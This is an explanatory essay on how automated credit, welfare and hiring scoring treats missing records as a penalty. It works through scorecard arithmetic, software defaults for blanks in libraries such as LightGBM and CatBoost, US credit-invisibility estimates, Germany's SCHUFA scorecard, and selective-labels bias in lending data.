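# Missing records as a penalty in automated scoring

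## What a missing record is and who has few records

In automated scoring, software turns facts about a person into a number or category. Lenders, welfare agencies and employers use the result to make or guide decisions about loans, benefits and jobs. Many of those facts come from records of formal economic activity, such as loan accounts, payslips, tax returns and dated contracts. A missing record is a fact about a person that the scoring system is designed to use but does not have, whatever the reason. People who work for cash, borrow from relatives or care for family without pay have many missing records, and they often get worse results because of them. If a person's actual risk, need or ability does not justify the worse result, the difference is a penalty for missing records.

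Marta, an invented market trader, has sold vegetables from the same stall for six years. Her customers pay cash, and she rents a room from an acquaintance without a written lease. Each spring she borrows from a cousin to buy stock, and she has always repaid him or her on time. A lender that requests her file from a credit bureau (a company that collects data on borrowing and repayment) gets nothing back. A welfare agency that searches payroll and tax databases finds no earnings, and Marta has no payslips to send when it asks for proof of her low income. An employer hiring a shop supervisor sees a CV that lists no company, job title or referee for the six years since she left school. The agency would think Marta poorer than she is if it treated the missing earnings as zero, and would fail to recognize that she is poor if it insisted on payslips.

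### How a score is made

A statistical scoring system is built from training data, which are records of past people whose outcomes the developer already knows, such as borrowers who did or did not repay. The developer uses these records to estimate how strongly each input, such as years of loan history, is associated with the outcome. The software then combines a new applicant's inputs into an output, usually a score or a probability, and the institution compares that output with a cut-off. For example, Nair and Crawford (2026) write in *The Market for Credit-Building*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York report, that a standard US apartment lease increasingly requires a minimum credit score of between 600 and 650.

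The MIT economist Catherine Tucker (2023), in *Algorithmic Exclusion*, describes the arrangement with the standard regression equation:

Y = Xβ + ε

Y is the outcome to predict, X is the list of inputs for one person, β is the set of weights that the developer estimated from other people's data, and ε is the part of Y that the inputs don't explain. Suppose Marta's lender starts every applicant at 500 points, adds 20 for each year of loan history and 60 for twelve months without a late payment, and approves at 620. A shop assistant with four years of card payments and none late in the past twelve months scores 500 + 80 + 60 = 640 and gets the loan. Marta's loan history is blank, which is different from zero. Software can't multiply 20 by a blank, so someone has to write an instruction for that case.

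Fixed-rule systems have inputs, an output and a cut-off too, but an official or manager sets the weights by hand. Larger machine-learning models replace the weighted sum with a more complicated formula. A large language model that ranks CVs does not need a fixed list of inputs. It processes whatever text the applicant supplies, so a job missing from that text leaves no blank field for a programmer to notice.

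Marta is probably absent from the lender's training data as well. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022), a paper on US fair-lending rules, identifies two groups missing from such data: people who have never had credit, and applicants whom lenders turned down, since nobody knows whether they would have repaid. It concludes that models trained directly on past loans should perform poorly for both. In Tucker's notation, that is a problem with β, the weights, whereas Marta's empty file is a problem with X and would remain even if the lender had estimated every weight perfectly.

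### Five reasons for a blank

The empty box on Marta's loan application could have come about in five ways, and the software receives the same empty box each time.

A record may be missing because nothing happened. If Marta had never borrowed from anyone, an empty credit file would be correct. The financial counsellors whom Nair and Crawford consulted see many clients under 30 who have never taken formal credit, though these clients may have borrowed from family.

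A record can also be missing because something happened and nobody recorded it, as with Marta and her cousin. Tucker (2025) points out in *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion* that US credit files have traditionally included mortgage payments but not rent. Many payday loans also go unreported. RealPage, a property-software company, charges renters $5 a month to report their rent, and a landlord with a few informal lets may find reporting too much trouble to set up. Even when rent is reported, no rule obliges lenders to consider it. The respondents in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021) attributed many missing data points to India's social infrastructure and systemic disparities.

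A third possibility is that somebody recorded the event but nobody linked it to the right person. Say Marta once paid off a phone in instalments, under a misspelt surname and at an address she has since left. Data firms join records with a "key", which might be a name, an address, an email or a phone number. Tucker's 2023 paper gives reasons why keys fail more often for poorer people. The poorest US households move often, sometimes into shelters or short-term housing, and phone companies reassign almost 35 million numbers a year. Tucker also reports a remark from researchers on US lending, who found more misspellings and missing address fields in loans to Black borrowers, though she calls this evidence anecdotal. Credit analysts use the term "fragment file" for a piece of someone's history that is missing from their main file. According to the Indian study, statistical fairness methods assume,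 usually without mention, that data correspond one-to-one to people.

The record may also be too old. Scoring models require a minimum amount of recent activity, and a file can fall short without any misconduct. Nair and Crawford's counsellors described older clients who had paid everything off, closed their accounts and, after seven or more years outside the credit system, effectively had no history left. One counsellor saw the same thing in clients who had spent more than seven years in prison.

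Finally, the person may have withheld the record, as Marta would if she thought her takings were none of the lender's business.

These reasons call for different responses. Better matching would recover the phone instalments but not the cousin's loans, which someone would have to ask about. If nothing happened, neither matching nor asking would turn up a record.

### Rubin's three mechanisms

Statisticians classify missing data another way, by what the chance of a blank depends on. The scheme goes back to Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, and the textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the three categories in their current form:

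- Missing completely at random: every case has the same chance of a blank. A disk failure at the bureau wipes one file in a thousand, and Marta's happens to be among them.
- Missing at random: the chance is the same for everyone within groups that the observed data define. The branch near Marta's market often loses the income page of its paper forms, and among that branch's applicants the loss has nothing to do with income.
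- Missing not at random: the chance varies for reasons outside the observed data, which can include the missing value itself. Marta leaves the box for monthly takings empty after a bad month, and so do other traders.

The name "missing at random" is confusing because such blanks do follow a pattern, which recorded facts (here, the branch) account for. Rubin worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the blanks. For likelihood and Bayesian methods, it is enough that the data are missing at random and that the parameters of the missingness process are distinct from those the analyst wants to estimate. Most simple fixes need the much stronger condition that data are missing completely at random, which the textbook describes as often unrealistic. For example, a lender who fills in Marta's income with the average for all applicants assumes that cash traders earn what everyone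 else earns.

Missing not at random is the hardest case, and the missing values could be either lower or higher than the recorded ones. Traders might skip the box after a poor month, but they might also skip it after a very good one, for fear of a tax bill. The lender cannot tell which from its data, because it would need the missing values to do so. The textbook recommends finding out more about why the values are missing, or testing how much the results change under different assumptions.

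### No score, a less accurate score, a lower score

Marta's lender has three obvious ways to handle a blank file. It can have the software return no score, fill the blanks with averages, or count them as zero. If the typical applicant has five years of loan history and nine in ten have a clean year, filling in averages gives Marta 500 + 100 + 54 = 654. She passes, but so does every other applicant with an empty file, reliable or not. Counting blanks as zero gives her 500, and the lender refuses her.

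If the lender had known about Marta's six years of repaying her cousin and counted them like bank loans, her score would have been 680. The whole 180-point shortfall is a penalty only if repaying a cousin predicts repaying a bank as accurately as a bank record does, and the lender would have to test that.

Tucker's argument centres on the missing score, which she calls "algorithmic exclusion". In 2023 the term meant that an algorithm cannot make a prediction about someone because it lacks the data. The December 2025 version of her argument, written for the Hamilton Project at the Brookings Institution, defines it as "failure or harm arising from insufficient input data". She separates training a model from using it to make a prediction from one person's data. Most work on algorithmic bias concerns training, but exclusion happens at the later step. She compares it to a satellite navigation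 system in a tunnel, where the map may be excellent but the device cannot show the driver which lane to take without a current position.

An audit that compares approval rates by race or sex covers only people who received a decision, so it may miss applicants who never received one because they lack a credit history or a formal job. Tucker therefore wants legislation on algorithmic bias to mention exclusion by name and auditors to count missing inputs and outputs. She argues that this would be fairly easy because a program can detect an absent input, whereas testing for discrimination often requires data on race or sex that firms are reluctant or unable to collect. She does not recommend what a firm should do once it has found the excluded people.

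Her best evidence comes from data brokers, the firms that compile and sell consumer profiles. In a 2019 test she reports, researchers recruited 35,000 panellists and asked brokers for their age and gender. Twelve of the 14 brokers listed returned a prediction for fewer than 2,400 people. A later and larger study, *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024), combined data from five field tests and 15 brokers. It found that better-off consumers were more likely to have a profile and to have an accurate one. Differences between the brokers' methods explained almost none of the variation in accuracy. Accuracy depended instead on the person being profiled, and the analysis linked it to time spent online and the number of devices owned.

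This is good evidence that thin data lead to both missing and less accurate predictions. It is weaker evidence about loans or jobs, because the brokers were profiling people for advertising, where an error does the person little harm. Tucker replies that many of the same firms supply data for credit and insurance decisions and background checks. She adds that many real systems, including some at companies linked to credit bureaus, make no prediction when an input is missing, rather than carefully estimating the missing value.

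Her framework is less useful when missing records lower a score. If Marta's lender counts blanks as zeros, the zeros serve as a kind of input and Marta receives an output, so an auditor counting missing outputs would find nothing wrong. The lender's statistics would count her like any other applicant with 500 points.

Tucker also allows two exceptions to the assumption that a prediction is better than none. The first covers systems that harm the people they have data on. She cites Palantir software that US immigration authorities use to detect undocumented people, and the Romani and Sinti people whose unusual naming practices and frequent moves helped many of them survive Nazi persecution. The second covers people who choose to leave no data, for example by avoiding credit cards and smartphones. She would exempt them so that her proposal does not become a reason for mass surveillance. This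 exemption is hard to apply because it depends on knowing why a record is missing, which an empty file doesn't show. Many people also leave few records partly by choice and partly not. Marta, for example, might prefer cash and also have no practical alternative.

Concern about people outside the data is older than Tucker's term. Lerman (2013), in *Big Data and Its Exclusions*, contrasted a Manhattan professional, whose phone, cards and toll payments generate data all day, with a part-time restaurant worker in Camden, New Jersey, who is paid in cash and has no phone. Lerman worried mostly that businesses and governments would plan around the habits of people like the professional and overlook those of people like the worker. Tucker asked what happens when an individual like the worker applies for something.

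### How many people

The United States has the most detailed published figures, at least for credit, and they have changed a good deal. In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, estimated that 25.9 million adults were "credit invisible" in December 2010, meaning that they had no credit record. The CFPB (2015) used a sample of records from one national credit bureau to estimate how many adults had records, then subtracted that number from the 2010 Census count. Any record missing from the sample therefore increased the estimated number of invisible adults.

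Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, report that the regulator's original sample omitted files consisting only of deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. People with such files were therefore counted as having no credit record. A smaller error lowered the count: the 2015 study accepted files containing only inquiries, which show that a lender once looked someone up but contain no information about borrowing. Correcting both errors reduces the 2010 estimate from 25.9 million people to 13.5 million. The estimate for 2020 is 7.0 million.

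| Share of US adults (%) | 2010, first estimate | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record with a score | 80.7 | 81.6 | 87.5 |
| Unscored: record too old | 4.1 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| Unscored: too little information | 4.2 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| No record (credit invisible) | 11.0 | 5.8 | 2.7 |

Most of the people who were no longer counted as invisible in the corrected figures became unscored, meaning that they have a record but the scoring model cannot produce a score from it. Few moved into the scored group, because a file of closed accounts or collections seldom contains enough information for a score. In 2020, 9.8 per cent of adults were unscored and 2.7 per cent had no record. In American Banker's *Credit invisibility is half the problem we thought it was*, Kelvin Chen of the Consumer Bankers Association suggested that having no record is so rare that it might need case-by-case treatment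 instead of broad campaigns, while Jennifer Tescher of the Financial Health Network said that the unscored were now the more important group. On these numbers Tescher has the better argument, since a lender that requires a score turns both groups away and the unscored group is larger.

The estimates come from one bureau and one commercial scoring model, and other models might score some of the same files. Kambara and Luce also had to guess which records were fragment files, and discarded those that disappeared within four years. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) gives almost the same totals, 7 million and 25 million, but calls the larger group "thin file", a phrase that elsewhere often means any record with few accounts, scored or not. Using data from the bureau Equifax, Nair and Crawford put people with no file or no score at 7.2 per cent of consumers at the end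 of 2025. That is well below the combined 12.5 per cent for 2020, but the source and definitions differ, so the gap does not measure progress. Nair and Crawford find these consumers concentrated in rural areas, on tribal lands and in some poorer urban counties such as the Bronx.

The nearest worldwide measure of missing work records is informal employment. People Matters' *Nearly 58% of global workforce still trapped in informal employment* reports that international labour statisticians agreed in 2023 to define it as work that labour law, taxation or social protection does not effectively cover, which comes close to describing people without payslips. The UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and economic growth* puts it at 57.9 per cent of all employment in 2025, and at nearly nine in ten workers in sub-Saharan Africa. In northern, southern and western Europe the share is 3.6 per cent,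 according to *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply* (Lennon, 2026). Some informal workers do have records, however. The UN page also reports that 79 per cent of adults worldwide had an account with a bank, mobile money provider or other financial institution in 2025, so many people in Marta's position have a dated payment history that a lender could ask to see.

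## How software turns a blank into points

Several people can decide what happens to a blank. The company that sells a score may decline to calculate it, a programmer may store the blank as a zero, and a developer may give blanks their own points or fill them in with an estimate. The makers of a software library may also have written a rule for blanks that the developer never looked at. Some of these choices show up in the output, but others leave a score that looks like one based on a full record.

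### Minimum-data rules

FICO, whose credit scores many US lenders use, scores roughly 91 per cent of credit files. FICO's *To Score or Not to Score?* (2018) gives the conditions. The consumer must be alive, at least one account must be six months old, and a creditor must have reported on at least one account within the past six months. Different accounts can meet the last two conditions. Someone who opened a first card in March has no score in June, and neither does someone whose last account closed a year ago. A file that contains only debts in collection or public records also gets no score.

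FICO defends the rule on grounds of accuracy, concluding in a paper that "a misleading score may be worse than no score at all". Its researchers built a trial score for people whose files held only collections or adverse public records. The score had a Gini index of 0.147, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for people who already qualify. The index runs from 0 for a score no better than chance to 1 for one that separates good and bad payers perfectly. The researchers also gave provisional scores to people with inactive files, and these scores became less informative the longer a file had been inactive. They had little data for building a better model, because only 18.8 per cent of the first group and 13 per cent of the second had repayment behaviour over the next two years that FICO could classify.

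That is a reasonable case for the files FICO tested, but it doesn't cover Marta, because the paper excludes people who have no file. It also leaves open what a lender does when no score comes back. FICO mentions that lenders have separate criteria for such applicants, which probably involve proof of substantial income or assets, or a product with tight controls such as a secured card. Marta has no payslips, so she would struggle to provide that proof. A lender can also turn away everyone without a score. FICO set the minimum for a score, but the lender decides what happens to applicants who don't meet it. A test of the scoring software would therefore show the missing score but not the refusal, which is in the lender's policy.

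Some scoring tools apply a much stricter rule by default. MathWorks' *formatpoints*, a documentation page for its MATLAB software, describes a scorecard on which one missing input cancels the whole score unless the developer has specified how to handle blanks.

### Blanks coded as zero

Many inputs are counts, such as the number of loan accounts or months of recorded employment. To produce them, a programmer typically matches a list of applicants against a table of accounts or jobs and counts the matches. Marta has no match, so her count is zero, though the programmer may not have noticed that recording a missing match as zero was a choice. A man whose file shows that he has closed all his accounts also gets zero, and so does a woman whose accounts are in the table under a misspelt surname. Zero can then mean either "no accounts" or "unknown", and a model that receives only the count can't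 distinguish them.

File formats can cause the same confusion. Large tables of inputs often consist mostly of zeros, so programmers save space with "sparse" files, which store only the other values. LightGBM, a library for building decision-tree models, reads the gaps in a sparse file as zeros unless the developer changes a setting. According to LightGBM's *Advanced Topics*, the alternative setting treats both the gaps and genuine zeros as missing. In XGBoost, a rival library, tree models treat the gaps as missing while linear models treat them as zeros, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. If someone converts the sparse file to an ordinary table, the conversion may write a zero into every gap, and the tree models will then read those zeros as real values. A change of file format can therefore change Marta's entry from "unknown" to "none" even though nobody has edited her record.

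A zero hurts an applicant when the input counts something that raises the score, as years of history usually do. Marta's zeros for loan history and for a clean year left her at 500 points. If her lender had counted late payments instead, her zero would have looked like a perfect record and earned her the 60 points for a clean year.

A developer can keep the two meanings apart with a missing indicator, an extra yes-or-no input that tells the model whether a value was missing. In a linear model, the input x and its indicator m together contribute

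βx + γm

For a true zero, x and m are both 0, so the contribution is 0. For a blank, the filled-in value x is 0 and the missing-value indicator m is 1, so the contribution is γ, a weight estimated from past people whose records had blanks. Anyone who can read the weights can see this penalty, but it is harder to see in more flexible models. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* reports that filling blanks with zeros and adding indicators often predicts well, but that the model may come to depend on complicated combinations of indicators, recorded values and filled-in values.

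### A separate category with its own points

A traditional credit scorecard is a logistic regression, a model that estimates the log of the odds of repayment, printed as a table of points. The developer divides each input into categories, such as age bands, and calculates a weight of evidence (WoE) for each one:

WoE = ln[(good in category ÷ all good) ÷ (bad in category ÷ all bad)]

"Good" customers repaid and "bad" ones did not. A category's weight is zero if it has the same mix of good and bad customers as the whole sample, and negative if it has a larger share of all bad customers than of all good ones. TIBCO's *Weight of Evidence (WoE) Overview* recommends the method for logistic regression because the method puts every input on one scale. Missing values can form a category with its own weight.

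MathWorks works through an example with 1,200 customers, 803 good and 397 bad. The data come from a 2011 textbook and are illustrative, so the numbers show how a scorecard operates and say nothing about how real borrowers behave. Thirty customers have no recorded age, of whom 19 are good and 11 bad:

WoE = ln[(19 ÷ 803) ÷ (11 ÷ 397)] = −0.158

To convert weights into points, MathWorks sets 500 points to mean odds of two good customers to one bad, and lets every further 50 points double the odds. One unit of log odds is then worth 50 ÷ ln 2 = 72.13 points, and even odds correspond to 450. The regression's constant, 0.702, brings the starting total to 450 + 72.13 × 0.702 = 500.7 points. The card divides this equally among its seven inputs, which gives each of them 71.5 neutral points, the number for a category that neither raises nor lowers the estimated odds. The coefficient for age is 0.574,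 so a missing age earns

71.5 + 72.13 × 0.574 × (−0.158) = 65.0 points

A blank age scores 6.5 points below neutral, but its effect on a particular person depends on their actual age. Customers under 33 get 54.1 points, so they would gain about 11 by leaving the box empty. Customers aged 58 or over get 96.8 and would lose about 32. On the same card, a missing housing status earns 74.1 points, slightly more than owning a home, because 27 of the 40 customers with no recorded status were good. A separate category for missing values can therefore raise a score as well as lower it.

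The developer decides whether blanks get their own category, and the training data determine its points. MathWorks' *Credit Scorecard Modeling with Missing Values* explains that the developer must turn this option on, or the software leaves customers with a blank out of that input's counts. The category's points appear in a row marked "missing" on the printed scorecard.

The points for a blank can also depend heavily on one or two customers. If one of the eleven bad customers with no recorded age had repaid, the category would have earned about 70.9 points, which is almost exactly neutral. If two had repaid, it would have earned about 77. Both figures assume the regression coefficient stays the same. MathWorks' *bininfo* warns developers to avoid categories with no good or no bad customers, because the formula then gives an infinite or undefined weight. Such categories can easily occur when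 only a handful of people have a blank.

### The worst points as a setting

Everyone in the MathWorks training data had a recorded income and job status, so the formula has no missing cases from which to calculate points for a blank in these inputs. If a new applicant leaves one blank, a setting determines the points. The default option, "NoScore", gives the applicant no total score. "ZeroWOE" gives neutral points, "MinPoints" gives the lowest points on the card for that input, and "MaxPoints" gives the highest. According to the documentation, MinPoints "penalizes the score if higher scores are better".

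MathWorks tests the card on eight applicants, the fourth of whom is 44, has a job status of "Unknown" and gives no income. This applicant's other six inputs add up to 422 points. MathWorks prints the results for NoScore and MinPoints, and its formulas yield the rest:

| Setting | Points for missing income | Total score | Implied chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoScore | None | None | None |
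| MinPoints | 29.4 | 451 | 50% |
| ZeroWOE | 71.5 | 493 | 35% |
| MaxPoints | 97.0 | 519 | 28% |

The last column comes from reversing the scale. A total of 493 is 43 points above even odds, so the odds of repayment are e^(43 ÷ 72.13), or about 1.8 to 1. The chance of default (failing to repay) is therefore 1 ÷ 2.8, or about 35 per cent. At 451 the odds are almost even.

The 29.4 points are the score for incomes below 29,000, a group in which 58 of 111 customers were bad. MinPoints thus puts anyone whose income is missing in the card's poorest and riskiest group. The data included no one with a missing income, so the 42-point drop from neutral is not based on any evidence about such people.

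The same setting also affects people who did answer. The card has only two job categories, "Employed" and "Unknown", so when the seventh test applicant enters "Freelancer", the software treats the answer as missing. Under MinPoints it earns 58.8 points, where "Employed" would have earned 86.9. The total is therefore 449 instead of 477, and the implied chance of default is 50 per cent instead of 41. Marta would get the same 58.8 points if she wrote "stallholder", as would an applicant who left the box empty, and no one could tell from the total score which had happened.

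An unfamiliar answer does not always lower an applicant's score. The sixth applicant enters "House" for housing status, which is another value the card doesn't have. Housing status does have a "missing" category estimated from data, so the applicant gets that category's 74.1 points.

### Absences on the SCHUFA scorecard

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, began introducing a new scorecard in 2026 and published its point values. *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026) lists the twelve criteria, whose points add up to a score between 100 and 999. Some missing records earn no points, so a person with neither a mortgage nor a loan guarantee gets 0 of 55 points, and a person whose identity no bank or similar firm has checked gets 0 of 38.

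Other absences earn full points. Having no credit line earns all 36 points for that criterion. Having no instalment loan earns all 66 points for recent loans and all 61 for remaining loan terms. It also earns 9 of 19 points for loan status, where an open loan earns 0 and a repaid one earns 19. Someone with no mortgage, guarantee, instalment loan, credit line or identity check would collect 172 of the 275 points available on these six criteria. SCHUFA's card therefore penalises missing credit on only some criteria, but it gives the same points to a person who has never borrowed and to one whose loans nobody reported.

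SCHUFA also gives no score for anyone with an open payment default, and it tells the enquiring firm about the default. A missing SCHUFA score can result from a bad record, whereas FICO withholds scores under its minimum-data rule when there is too little recent information.

*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the consumer federation vzbv, reviews complaints about the new score that advice centres received between March and May 2026. A 22-year-old objects to losing points for circumstances that come with being young. Another consumer objects that the criterion on the age of the oldest credit card, worth up to 81 points, disadvantages people who never saw a need for a card. A third, who reported more than 300,000 euros in liquid funds and no debts, had a score of 695. The federation states that it selected these cases because they were striking, and that they cannot be used to judge how common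 such problems are. According to Jäger, SCHUFA replied that two thirds of people aged 18 to 25 have a "good" or "excellent" score. A young person may still lose points for a short history and end up in one of these classes. Banks are not due to use the new score until 2028, so its effect on bank loans will take time to appear.

### Filling in an average

Imputation replaces a blank with an estimate before the model calculates anything. MathWorks lists the mean, the median, the most common value and a constant as simple choices. More elaborate methods estimate the value from customers with similar answers. The developer usually chooses the method, but some software has a default. Linear models from the software company H2O.ai, for example, fill in the mean by default, according to its documentation page *Missing Values*.

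On the MathWorks card, how much this lowers a score depends on the input. The median income is in the 35,000 to 40,000 category, so filling in the median gives the fourth applicant 70.1 points, barely below neutral. Job status has no median, so a developer might fill in the most common answer instead. That answer is "Unknown", which covers 635 of the 1,200 customers. It gives 58.8 points, the lowest number for that input, so this seemingly neutral rule has the same effect as MinPoints.

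Software can also replace a blank with a value far from the average. H2O.ai's Driverless AI, a program that builds models automatically, lets developers set the value that its neural networks receive in place of a blank. According to *Missing and Unseen Levels Handling*, the default is −5, meaning five standard deviations below the mean. If loan histories average five years with a standard deviation of three, a blank enters the network as a loan history of minus ten years. The network can learn a suitable effect for this value if many past customers had blanks, but if none did, it extrapolates from the people with the shortest histories, which could produce a very low score. A developer can set the value to 0 to use the mean instead.

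Unless the developer tracks which values the software filled in, a score based on three real inputs and four estimates looks the same as one based on seven real inputs.

### Default branches in decision trees

A decision tree sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether their loan history is longer than two years, and gives a prediction for each final group. Boosted-tree models, including those made with XGBoost and LightGBM, add up the predictions of many small trees. A blank loan history cannot be compared with two years, so each question needs a default branch for missing values.

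If the training data contain blanks, the software usually tries them on both branches at each question and keeps the branch that gives the smaller prediction error. H2O.ai says that its software therefore interprets a missing value as "missing for a reason". As with the separate category on a scorecard, past outcomes determine the effect of a blank. But the effect is spread over every tree that uses the input, so there is no single row of points to read, and the same blank can help a person at one question and hurt them at another.

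By default, CatBoost, another boosted-tree library, treats a missing number as lower than every recorded one, a mode called "Min" in CatBoost's *Missing values processing*. Applicants with no recorded loan history are then grouped with those who have the shortest, unless the tree separates the two groups, which CatBoost always considers during training. Developers can also choose "Max", which treats a missing number as higher than every recorded one, or "Forbidden", which treats any missing value as an error.

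When the training data contain no blanks, the software can't learn how to handle them, and libraries follow different rules. AlbertoEAF (2020) asked about this case on LightGBM's public forum, in *What happens with missing values during prediction?* One of the project's developers replied that the software converts a missing number to zero and then applies the question as usual. A missing category goes to the branch for all categories that the question doesn't name. scikit-learn's *HistGradientBoostingClassifier* and H2O.ai's boosted trees send blanks to whichever branch received more of the training data.

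Suppose Marta's lender trains a tree on 1,000 past borrowers, all with a recorded loan history. Five per cent of the 800 with more than two years of history defaulted, as did 20 per cent of the 200 with less. The scikit-learn and H2O.ai rule groups Marta with the 800, so her estimated risk of default is 5 per cent. The LightGBM rule treats her blank as zero years and groups her with the 200, so her estimated risk is 20 per cent. The lender has no data on people with blank histories, and the difference comes entirely from its choice of library.

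Developers have objected to both rules. AlbertoEAF suggested filling in the mean or median. The LightGBM developer agreed that this would be better than zero but thought users could easily do it themselves. In *missing values during prediction should throw an Exception*, another user, rmminusrslash, pointed out that LightGBM would return a prediction without warning even if every input were missing, and proposed an error message, or at least a warning.

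In the scikit-learn discussion *BUG(?) Missing-values in RandomForest only during inference time*, the original poster argues that the majority rule pushes records with blanks towards whichever outcome was more common in training, and proposes choosing the branch at random in proportion to the training data. Other contributors raised the computation this would require, and one thought there was no right or wrong strategy. Random choice would remove this bias on average, but two identical loan applicants could get different scores, which a lender would find hard to defend.

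Documentation on this can be unreliable. H2O.ai's Driverless AI page says that LightGBM follows the majority path when the training data had no blanks, which contradicts what the LightGBM developer says. The safest way to find out how an installed version handles a blank is to test it with one.

### Learned penalties and typed-in penalties

The MathWorks card has "missing" rows for both age and income. The 65.0 points for a missing age were learned from the repayment of 30 past customers whose age was missing. That is a small sample, so the penalty may be inaccurate, but it can be checked against outcomes. The 29.4 points for a missing income were set by a developer who selected MinPoints. That number comes from data about customers with low recorded incomes, so applying it to missing incomes is only as sound as the developer's reason for doing so.

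An auditor can first check whether the training data contained any blanks for the input. If it didn't, the model learned nothing about blanks, so the penalty must come from a setting or a built-in rule. If it did, the auditor of a scorecard can recalculate the points from the counts of good and bad customers and the regression coefficients. MathWorks' display function prints a "missing" row for every input, and the auditor can check whether the calculation for age gives the 65.0 shown there. A missing row that instead matches the lowest points for its input suggests MinPoints, and one at 71.5 suggests ZeroWOE. The settings file can confirm either.

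Tree models and neural networks have no such row. To measure the penalty, the auditor can delete one value from each of several complete applications and score them again. To find out where the penalty comes from, which this test doesn't show, the auditor can copy the training data, change the recorded outcomes of people with blanks and retrain the model on the copy. A penalty the model learned from the data will change with those outcomes, while one set by a fixed rule should stay much the same.

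Neither test will detect blanks that became zeros before they reached the model. The auditor needs the original data to find those, such as the credit bureau's reply, which shows whether the bureau reported "no accounts" or "no file found". A rule that rejects applicants without a score is also outside the model, so the auditor has to read the lender's policy to find it.

Jäger's table shows that a missing identity check earns 0 of 38 points at SCHUFA, but it contains no repayment figures, so readers outside the company cannot tell whether SCHUFA estimated the zero from repayment data or chose it. vzbv explains that European data protection law requires credit bureaus to tell people which data influence their score and how. Some consumers in its review asked SCHUFA for these details and received only general explanations.

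## When an absence predicts the outcome and when it only seems to

On MathWorks' example scorecard, a missing age costs points because 11 of the 30 past customers with no recorded age failed to repay. A lender can defend that as accuracy. Statisticians call the pattern informative missingness, a statistical link between the absence of a value and the outcome that the model predicts. Applied to people without credit files, the defence runs as follows:

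1. The lender recorded how loans turned out for people with files and for people without them.
2. The people without files defaulted more often.
3. People lack files today for the same reasons as before.
4. A lower score for someone without a file is therefore accurate.

If the first three statements are true, Marta's lower score correctly reflects the average risk of applicants whose records look like hers. For example, traders who leave the box for monthly takings blank after a bad month are probably riskier than the rest, and a lender whose model ignored the blank would lend them too much. But each statement can also be false without the lender's own data showing it.

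### Outcomes known only for approved applicants

Suppose 1,000 people without files apply to Marta's lender, and 10 per cent of them would default if they all received loans. Applicants with files default at the same rate, so a missing file does not predict default. The lender is wary of missing files anyway and approves only 40 of the 1,000, all of whom want urgent loans with a high fee. Ten of the 40 default. A developer who trains a model on these loans finds a default rate of 25 per cent for people without files. On a scorecard where every 50 points double the odds of repayment, the difference between 10 and 25 per cent takes 79 points off the score of anyone without a file.

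A significance test won't reveal the mistake. If the lender had picked the 40 at random, ten or more would have defaulted only about once in 200 tries, so a statistician would conclude that luck doesn't explain the gap. That is correct, because the urgent borrowers in this example do default more. But the model wrongly attributes their defaults to the missing file. The lender might have prevented this by recording which loans were urgent and also making urgent loans to people with files.

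The error can also favour applicants without files. Say a loan officer interviews all 1,000 of them at length and approves the 40 who give the most convincing account of their finances. One of the 40 defaults, so the model learns a default rate of 2.5 per cent and gives people without files 106 points more than people with them, although the two groups are equally risky.

Selective labels are outcomes that exist only for the people whom earlier decisions let through. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) takes the term from a 2017 study of bail by Lakkaraju and colleagues. A judge decides which defendants to release while they await trial, and only those released have a chance to reoffend during that time.

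In lending, the outcome is often unknown for most applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications that LendingClub, a US online lender, received in 2012. LendingClub rejected 337,277 of them. Of the 53,367 people who got loans, 8,644 defaulted, or 16 per cent. The default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 2 per cent, if everyone LendingClub rejected would have repaid, to 89 per cent, if none of them would have.

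Lenders rarely find out where in such a range the truth lies, because that means lending to people they would normally refuse. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company making small loans in Spain, which did so by approving 1,967 applications at random. Of these loans, 66 per cent fell at least three months behind on repayment, compared with 39 per cent of the 39,579 that Monedo had approved in the usual way. Judged only by the loans approved in the usual way, applicants would have looked much safer than they were. These figures cover applicants of every kind, so they don't show which way selection distorts the results for people without files.

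The same problem affects any test of a finished model. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, trained many versions of one model. They ranked the versions by accuracy on accepted borrowers, then again on a sample that also included people the lender would have refused. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.013, so a lender's results on its own borrowers were almost no help in choosing the version that was most accurate on the wider sample. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes more generally that data of this kind do not determine a model's average error, or its differences in error between groups, without further assumptions.

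### How a strict loan officer can produce a lenient model

People often assume that a model trained on a prejudiced officer's decisions will be prejudiced in the same way. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that the opposite can happen. Their main example is police searches, but they extend the result to loans and hiring. An officer sees things about applicants that never enter the data, such as how well they answer questions, and approves those whose expected repayment clears a bar. For applicants with the same recorded facts,

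repayment rate among the approved = repayment rate among all + average unrecorded advantage of those who cleared the bar

An officer who dislikes empty files holds people who have them to a higher standard. Only the most impressive are accepted, so the last term grows and the model learns to associate empty files with good customers. Rambachan and Roth call this "bias reversal", and the interview example is an instance of it.

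The model inherits the officer's prejudice if the developer trains it to predict the officer's decision instead of repayment, or counts everyone the officer refused as a bad outcome. The urgent loans are a different case, because that lender chose borrowers for the fee they would pay and not for their chance of repaying. To know which way a model errs on empty files, one therefore has to find out how the lender chose the few applicants with empty files that it approved.

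An overestimate of default risk is also likely to last longer than an underestimate. If a model predicts that 2.5 per cent of people without files will default, the lender will approve many of them, see about 10 per cent default, and correct the model. If it predicts 25 per cent, the lender will stop approving them and collect no new outcomes that could show that the figure is too high. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which training only on accepted people produces a model arbitrarily far from the right one. The overestimate, which hurts applicants, can therefore persist for years unless the lender approves some people without files as a trial, as Monedo did.

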